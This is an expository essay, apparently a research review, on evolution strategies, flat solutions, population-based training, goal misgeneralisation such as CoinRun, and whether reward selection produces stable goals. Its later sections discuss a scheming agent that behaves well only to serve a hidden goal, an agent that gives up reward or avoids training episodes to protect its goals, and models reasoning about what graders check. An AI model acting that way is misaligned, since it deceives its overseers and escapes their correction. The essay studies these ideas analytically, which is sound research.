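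Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, used two-parameter examples to show further limits of the cloud average. In one, ES with large noise stopped early on a path that narrowed as the reward rose, while an ordinary gradient method reached the end. In another, high rewards formed a ring around a hole with zero reward. ES with large noise centred its cloud on the hole, so the copies' average reward was high, but the central network, which a designer would normally use, received zero reward.

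### Robustness of simulated walkers

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES produces more robust networks in a realistic task. They trained simulated humanoids with a genetic algorithm, ES and the policy-gradient method TRPO. All three methods used the same network architecture, with about 167,000 parameters, and each was stopped at a reward of around 6,000. For each of ten networks per method, they generated 1,000 altered copies and ran each copy for 100 episodes. The robustness score was the median copy's reward divided by the original network's.

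With noise of σ = 0.02, the ES networks were significantly more robust than those trained by the genetic algorithm or TRPO (p < 0.01). This test favoured ES, which had trained with the same noise. The genetic algorithm had used noise about nine times smaller, because larger mutations destabilised it. However, its networks were less robust than TRPO's even when Lehman and colleagues altered them only by that smaller amount.

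Copying the best networks is not enough to make them robust to random changes in their parameters. The genetic algorithm kept the top 5% of a population of 12,501, but it scored each network by its own reward, not by the rewards of its possible offspring. TRPO doesn't alter parameters at random, but its random actions may have made its networks more robust, since *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that policy gradients also smooth the reward landscape. This smoothing can hide the best policy if that policy lies on a narrow peak, as it does for a simulated quadrotor.

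*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) argues that the contrast in the two-parameter examples fades in large networks. Finite differences estimate a slope by changing the parameters and measuring the change in reward. The ES estimate differs mainly in how it weights parameter changes of different lengths. With two parameters, these lengths vary by about 52% of their average, but with 167,000 they vary by less than 0.2%, so the two estimates become nearly proportional.

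This is a fair objection to treating ES as a fundamentally different method, but ES still favours flat regions. With large perturbations, finite differences would also favour parameter settings whose neighbours perform well. Raisbeck and colleagues themselves say that the shared estimate matches the ordinary gradient only if the noise is small.

Lehman and colleagues leave open whether robustness to parameter noise also protects an agent from other disturbances, such as a push or a new opponent.

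### Survival of the flattest

Biologists had already seen selection favour flat regions in digital organisms, the self-copying programs of Avida. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the organisms in these 12 pairs competed, the faster one won at low mutation rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

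The reason is the same as for the peak and the plateau. An organism that copies itself 1.5 times as fast loses its advantage if its offspring are less than two thirds as likely to be viable. At an average of two mutations per copy, only about 14% of offspring have none, so success depends mostly on how well the mutants do. Wilke and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* points out that at high mutation rates the flattest organism is also the fittest, because robustness to mutation is part of fitness.

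Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the result under the original conditions. But when they randomised the order in which organisms first got processor time, one of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. In the other 11, the slower organism took over at an average of about 2.0 mutations per copy, compared with 1.4 in the original study. The mutation rate at which it took over was higher in eight pairs, about the same in two and lower in one. The effect is therefore real, but the mutation rate it requires depends partly on chance.

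In a separate experiment with 180 lineages, *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* also found that high mutation rates favoured robustness, while population size had no direct effect. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that later work extended survival of the flattest to phages (viruses that infect bacteria).

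A lineage can also protect its offspring by mutating less, without moving to a flatter region. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 neural networks that learned to copy their own genotypes, with copying errors as the only mutations. Over 6,000 generations, both the mutation rate and the effects of new mutations evolved. In ES with a fixed σ, lineages can't mutate less, because σ sets the size of the mutations.

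### Flat solutions in language models

*ESSAM* (2026) claims that ES tends to drive language models towards sharp solutions that generalise poorly, the opposite of what Lehman and colleagues found. It therefore combines ES with sharpness-aware search. Such a search generally finds nearby parameters where performance is worse, calculates the update there and applies it to the original parameters.

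The size of the noise may explain part of the disagreement. For small σ, the average reward of the cloud is approximately

$$J(\theta)\approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

The second derivatives are negative on a peak, and more so on a sharp one, so the last term penalizes sharpness. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.001 for their language-model agents, compared with 0.02 for the humanoids, which makes the penalty 400 times weaker for the same total curvature. But language models have far more parameters, and each adds a term to the sum, so the smaller σ doesn't settle which solutions are flatter.

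*ESSAM* reports better results than plain ES on grade-school mathematics, and better generalisation on five harder mathematics tests and a coding test. This is only indirect evidence about flatness, because a model can generalise better for other reasons. The random drift that Hoy and colleagues measured also suggests that pretrained models are already flat in most directions.

### Discarding learners that collapse

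Population-based training regularly overwrites bad learners, which can hide collapses without preventing them. Suppose each of 32 learners has a 10% chance of collapsing in every training interval, and the program replaces each collapsed learner with a copy of an intact one. The best learner will almost always look fine. But every learner still has a 10% chance of collapsing in the next interval, and a single learner trained without replacement would have only a 12% chance of getting through 20 intervals.

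Selection can reduce collapses if some learners are more fragile than others and copies inherit that fragility. Suppose half the learners have a 10% chance of collapse in each interval and half have a 1% chance. After 20 intervals, the less fragile group makes up about 87% of the population on average, and the average chance of collapse has fallen from 5.5% to 2.2%. Rahn and colleagues' results suggest that fragility depends on a learner's parameters, which its copies inherit. But if fragile learners get higher returns between collapses, for example by using a faster gait, selection by return could favour them.

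Flajolet and colleagues say that one benefit of using a population is more stable training. This could mean that each learner becomes steadier, or only that the best score in the population does.

A more direct method is to select the updates. Before accepting an update, Rahn and colleagues estimated how the policy would perform after one more update, and they rejected the proposed update if the average of the worst outcomes became clearly lower. After only 40 training steps, this reduced the chance of collapse more than ordinary TD3 training did. Selection here does more than hide failures, because it changes the policy that training continues from.

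Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tested this method on four simulated robots, along with a less computationally demanding one that penalises extreme values in the critic's predicted range of returns. The table shows the standard deviation of return after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalising extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
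| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Rejecting updates reduced the spread by 12% to 20% on three tasks but increased it by 40% on HalfCheetah. The penalty worked much better on Hopper and Walker2D, but made behaviour on HalfCheetah even less steady. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO needs no correction on HalfCheetah because its critic already tracks the swings in return. The critic's correlation with those swings was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and 0.20 to 0.50 on the other tasks. Their explanation fits the results, but four tasks are too few to establish the cause.

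### Survivorship in reported results

Researchers can make the same selection when they report results. Wang and colleagues tested their language-model agents every eight steps and used the checkpoint from each method that scored best on a validation set. A run of 112 steps gives 14 checkpoints. If all 14 were equally good and the test had a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high. Reporting only the best checkpoint also leaves out any drop in performance before or after it.

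The same problem arises with seeds. If final returns have a standard deviation of 500 between seeds, the best of ten runs will be about 770 above the average. Flajolet and colleagues recommend running many seeds to avoid flawed conclusions, but this helps only if researchers report all the runs.

Testing the chosen agent again removes much of the luck from its score. The genetic algorithm in the humanoid experiment scored each network on only five episodes, so some of its 12,501 networks would have ranked highly by chance. Lehman and colleagues ran the top 20 for another 100 episodes each, chose the one closest to a reward of 6,000, and measured the unaltered network's performance over 1,000 trials. But retesting can't show what happened to the discarded networks. The study of 180 digital lineages analysed robustness only in the 62 whose organisms could perform all four required tasks, so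 its result may not apply to the rest.

### Steady populations with unsteady members

A population's average can stay steady while its members vary widely. On Walker2D, a PPO agent's return had a standard deviation of 799 after one update. If 100 such agents varied independently, the standard deviation of their average return would be about 80, while each agent's would still be 799.

The averages also don't show what individuals do. Suppose 10,000 foragers go around the rock on route C, half on the left and half on the right. Each forager may always use the same side, or each may pick a side at random every day. The population looks the same and the average return is 4 units in both cases, but only the foragers that always use the same side behave steadily.

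Selection can hold the average reward constant while the population keeps cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Where agents reproduce, their number may also stay the same while new lineages replace old ones. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) describes such communities as in a dynamic steady state rather than at an optimal fixed point. To find out whether an individual agent's behaviour is steady, researchers have to follow it through repeated episodes and updates, including any that end in failure.

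## Whether selection by reward produces agents with stable goals

An agent has a stable goal if it keeps pursuing the same outcome in new surroundings and after further training. Reward alone can't establish that an agent has one. Suppose one forager looks for the most food, while another has learned to take the rightmost corridor. If route C has the most food and is always on the right, both foragers earn 4 units in every episode. Selection then favours neither, and their behaviour differs only once the food moves.

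The same gap appears in predictions about advanced AI systems. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris consider three kinds of system that could all behave in ways training favours: those that pursue reward for its own sake, those with a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and those with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

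### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

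The reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But "go right" and "get the coin" produced the same return in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

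A simplified calculation shows why a few levels with the coin in an unusual place matter. Suppose each coin is worth 1, and a policy that runs to the end of the level misses any coin placed elsewhere. If the coin is elsewhere in a fraction *q* of levels, a policy that seeks the coin earns *q* more on average. Under the replicator equation, the share of coin-seekers takes 4.6/*q* units of time to rise from 1% to 50%. That is 23 units if *q* is 20% and 230 if *q* is 2%. If *q* is zero, the share stays at 1%.

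Varying the reward's position didn't help as quickly in every game. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

Another game rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

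#### Two proxies in one agent

Besides its policy, the CoinRun agent had a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the policy had learned to reach the end wall or just to go right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would be misleading.

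Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. In a grid world, they compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular cell with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. By this test, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when the starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

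*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a different method generalised correctly. This agent kept learning in the test levels, though without any information about reward, so the result is weaker evidence about how a goal generalises to levels the agent has never seen.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The CoinRun experiments changed the simulated world after training ended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also changed the goal during training. Their agents walked through newly generated mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

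Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes that no agent had seen. Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

Most of the agents' choices fitted a simple ranking of the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating, and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more common choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every maze was new, so the agents had to make different moves each time to reach the object they preferred, which meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here.

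Features of the first goal often kept their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, while the new feature gained less than it would have alone. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches some target *V*, which gives the update

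$$w \leftarrow w+\frac{V-v}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Here *w* lists the hidden variables that determine the feature values, φ marks which features the goal has, and *v* is the goal's current value. The matrix *S* describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses features with one another. If all features are equally easy to learn and never confused, *w* is the list of feature values, and training splits the shortfall *V* − *v* equally between the goal's features.

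For example, suppose the target is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. A black cross is now worth 2, so training on it next adds 1 to black and 1 to cross.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent with the values in the second row would prefer a red ring to a black one, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching black objects. Once the agent is attracted to the cross, learning to value black adds little reward. If the order of training is reversed, the agent prefers the black ring instead.

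The model, which had 57 fitted parameters, predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than any rival model, including a version that used only the latest training stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain a fairly small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, one type of network and at most two stages, and it is unclear how long an early goal would persist under further training.

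It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models so that their success in training would not carry over. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model, and 375 multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with "Distribution: B". The researchers wrote answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which policy produced it.

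After supervised training on an equal mix of these answers, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reward on 480 type-A prompts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, whichever name the model used. The table shows the average over five seeds.

| | Before training by reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers from Alice | about 0.5 | about 1 |
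| Accuracy on type A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on type B | 0.40 | 0 |

Training on type B instead made Bob take over, and the model then refused type-A questions. The questions are identical apart from the label, so the drop to zero doesn't mean they were too hard. Accuracy on B is roughly Bob's share times his accuracy, and his share fell to zero.

Accuracy on A did not double when Alice's share did, because the accuracy tests always took the model's most probable output, which magnifies any small lead that one character has on a question. In preliminary tests that sampled answers at random, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

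#### Why the better policy takes over

The theorem behind the experiment covers a mixture of fixed policies whose shares *w*ᵢ come from a softmax of preferences *y*ᵢ. If training follows the plain gradient in continuous time, the share of every policy with less than the highest reward falls to zero. The proof tracks *u*ᵢ = *e*^(−*y*ᵢ), which grows as a policy loses preference. With *Z* for the sum of all the *e*^(*y*ᵢ), the gap between a worse policy *j* and a best policy *i* changes at the rate

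$$\frac{d}{dt}(u_j-u_i)=\frac{r_i-r_j}{Z}$$

This rate is always positive. The hard part of the proof is to show that *Z* doesn't grow fast enough to keep the gap finite. Since *u*ᵢ never rises for a best policy, *u*ⱼ must grow without limit. *w*ⱼ can't exceed *u*ᵢ(0)/*u*ⱼ, so *w*ⱼ falls to zero.

The theorem depends only on rewards earned in training, so it doesn't restrict what the winning policy does outside training. In a real network, updates could also change the policies themselves, for instance by teaching Alice to answer type-B questions, but in this experiment they mainly changed which policy the model used.

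#### More question types, and questions with dates

A larger version used six question types, A to F, and all 20 policies that answer exactly three of them. Training by reward on A, D and F favoured the one policy that answers all three over the other 19, which answer two, one or none of them. The favoured policy's share rose to nearly 1, and accuracy rose to about 60% on the trained types and fell to zero on B, C and E.

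Another version labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027. The supervised data mixed three policies: 80% of it answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones, 15% did the same with a cutoff of 2025, and 5% with a cutoff of 2026. Training by reward on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy the most common, at 81%. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so regular training on recent tasks never prepared the model for the next year.

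The 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on questions from 2025, so the result of the first round depended on their starting shares. The 2025 policy began with a three-to-one lead in the data and ended with a lead of at least four to one. This fits the earlier result that the plain gradient widens the lead of one option over an equally good one.

#### An artificial mixture

Accuracy on the untrained type also fell to zero with three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The same happened when the two types were different sets of questions instead of the same questions with different labels. In another variant, the policies reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name. After training on type B, the model refused most type-A questions, but it occasionally switched back to English and answered correctly.

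However, the supervised training also removed the most useful policy. The original model answered both types of question, with an accuracy of about 65%, but the mixture contained only policies that refused one type. A policy that answered everything would have earned about as much reward as Alice on type A, so training on A alone would not have favoured either. The experiment therefore shows that reward can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training would do so. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as existence proofs and say they found it hard to make the set-up more natural in several ways at once.

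### When reasoning about reward spreads

A trained model could also reason explicitly about how to get reward, for example by considering what a grader probably checks and producing that. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models that already reason about which behaviour a grader is likely to score best. But a model doesn't need such reasoning to get high reward, since it could in principle memorise a good action for every training task.

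A toy model from 2026 treats its spread as a race. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If *p* is the share of attempts with such reasoning, the average reward is

$$J = p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

*s*_R is the average reward of attempts that reason about reward, and *s*_L is the average reward of the rest. In the toy model, *s*_L is called the local skill because it comes from habits that suit a particular task. Training raises *p* while *s*_R is greater than *s*_L. But each skill also improves with practice, and if reward-seeking is rare, almost all the practice is of the local skill, so *s*_L may catch up with *s*_R before reward-seeking has spread.

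Transfer between tasks can change whether reward-seeking or task-specific learning prevails. Trying to work out what the grader rewards may help on many tasks, while knowing the layout of one maze helps only in that maze. If reward-seeking transfers better, each added task makes it spread faster without speeding up task-specific learning. The critical diversity is the smallest number of training tasks at which reward-seeking takes over.

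Suppose the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, *p*, starts at 0.1% and has to reach 50% before local skill catches up. The logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then has to rise by 6.9. If training on one task raises it by 0.5 in that time, and the gains from different tasks add up, 14 tasks are enough. Starting at 0.01%, it would take 19. These figures assume *p* follows the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, a tenfold lower starting share would require about ten times as many tasks, because that gradient barely changes rare behaviour.

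The toy model's simulations included up to 10,000 tasks with different starting skills and with stronger transfer between similar tasks. The same pattern held if reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. When reward-seeking started with a lower share, the pattern required more diverse training.

These assumptions are more doubtful than the calculation. A program that can identify what the tests check still has to write working code, so reward-seeking may depend on local skill and have little advantage of its own. Local skills may also transfer as widely as reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many tasks and involves no reasoning about reward. Sorting attempts into two kinds also ignores those that fall in between.

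No experiment has yet tested the toy model's predictions. To test them, researchers would need to set the starting share, the skill advantage and the amount of transfer in a language model, then see whether reward-seeking takes over at the predicted number of tasks. A mixture like Alice and Bob, with one character that reasons about the grader, might be a practical way to control the starting share.

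### Whole policies or parts of a policy

Researchers disagree about whether selection by reward acts on whole policies or on parts of them. If it acts on whole policies, those that collect the most reward should spread, including any that deliberately seek it. If it acts on parts, training strengthens whatever was active when the reward came, which could be an interest in food, a habit of turning right or a thought about the grader.

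Imperfect rewards support the whole-policy view. A system that understands its situation can do the task when that earns reward and exploit the grader when that earns more. A system that cares only about the task misses the reward from exploiting the grader, so training should favour the system that does both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances than narrow ones, which would favour a single goal that works across all tasks.

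By contrast, *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that reward selects a model's parameters and is not something the model receives. The essay compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit. By this account, training may produce goal-directed behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. But the comparison fits genetic algorithms better than policy gradients, because policy gradient methods change a single network in many small steps.

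The argument for parts depends on those small steps. A network that pursues reward might earn more than the current one, but training can reach it only through a series of nearby networks. A comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that if those intermediate networks earn little, selection may never reach the one that pursues reward. The reply is that a system that already understands its task and its grader may need only a small change to start using that understanding.

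For motives that a model writes down before acting, the two views make the same prediction on average. Suppose a forager first writes a motive *z* and then takes an action *a*. The REINFORCE update uses the gradient of the log-probability of both:

$$(R-b)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(z)+\nabla\log\pi(a\mid z)\big]$$

A high reward makes whatever motive the forager wrote beforehand more probable, even if the motive had no effect on the action. But averaged over many episodes, the preference for a motive *z* changes in proportion to π(*z*)(*R̄*_z − *R̄*), where π(*z*) is the probability that the forager writes that motive, *R̄*_z is the average reward when it does, and *R̄* is the average reward overall. On average, a motive that has no effect on reward therefore becomes no more probable, while one that increases reward does, just as a whole policy that earns more reward spreads through a population.

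The views still differ when an agent can influence its own training. Suppose a forager has always eaten raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and a blueberry with a reward of 100 now lies in a maze. If the forager never enters the maze, training has no blueberry episode to reinforce. A forager that understood its training might stay away on purpose, because eating the blueberry would change what it pursues. Critics reply that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and that planning algorithms choose actions with high predicted reward. But planners usually also rely on a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward, as the critic network in CoinRun did.

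One possible test for stable goals would combine both kinds of selection. In some episodes, the total reward would decide which whole policies the program copies. In others, it would only adjust a single policy through gradient updates. The agent would know which kind of episode it was in. An agent that wanted to spread unchanged would try to earn as much reward as possible in the copying episodes, but might give up reward in the others to protect its goals. Population-based training already combines copying with gradient updates, but the Capture the Flag agents had no information to tell the two apart.

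It is also unclear whether hidden goals would last. A scheming agent behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other long-term goal. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the extra reasoning this requires might atrophy if it never affects behaviour in training, leaving an agent that simply pursues success. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that that model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them.

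### Human evolution as evidence

Human evolution is a familiar example of selection that produced agents with goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that people care more about proxies such as food and love than about reproduction. On this view, we should also expect a system selected by reward to pursue things that were only correlated with reward in training.

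Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and ordinary AI training because evolution shapes a brain that then learns for itself, rather than training a finished mind. Some of what a person learns is lost when they die, and culture passes some of it on to the next generation. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. To reproduce this situation, developers would have to build a system with its own internal learning rule, give that rule no information about what they want, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer training process, and let it run unsupervised. Ordinary training instead changes the finished network directly at every step.

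This dispute is about whether an agent's parameters encode behaviour or a process that will learn behaviour later. The theorem that tiny mutations follow the fitness gradient on average doesn't settle it, because the theorem describes only how the parameters change.

CuriousApe11 raised a similar objection in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. In reply, Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but noted that others, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If they are right, evolution specified more of the finished mind, and the comparison with training is closer. Byrnes thought evolution could still illustrate that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent whose goal is to maximise that reward. CoinRun now illustrates this without the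 biological complications.

Another objection is that evolution never consistently favoured the same traits, whereas a developer can keep rewarding the same thing. Dark peppered moths spread when soot blackened English cities, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. People also still want much of what selection favoured, including sex, children and the survival of those children. Contraception changes how people trade off these desires, but the desires are largely the same.

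This weakens the claim that humans abandoned the goal evolution gave them. But the difficulty remains, because desires that selection favoured in one environment still lead to different results in another. The CoinRun agent likewise kept doing what had earned reward in training.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is closer to breeding dogs from wolves than to natural selection, because developers choose the environments as well as the rewards. This control is an advantage, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. But it helps only if developers know which situations to include. The designers of CoinRun's training levels also chose the environment, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

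The comparison with human evolution fits some simulated worlds better than it fits ordinary training. In these worlds, agents inherit a reward and learn from it during their lives, so selection shapes a learning process, as Pope says evolution does. This kind of selection doesn't necessarily favour a stable goal, since Bailey's populations survived a rising supply of coins only if their inherited reward could change.
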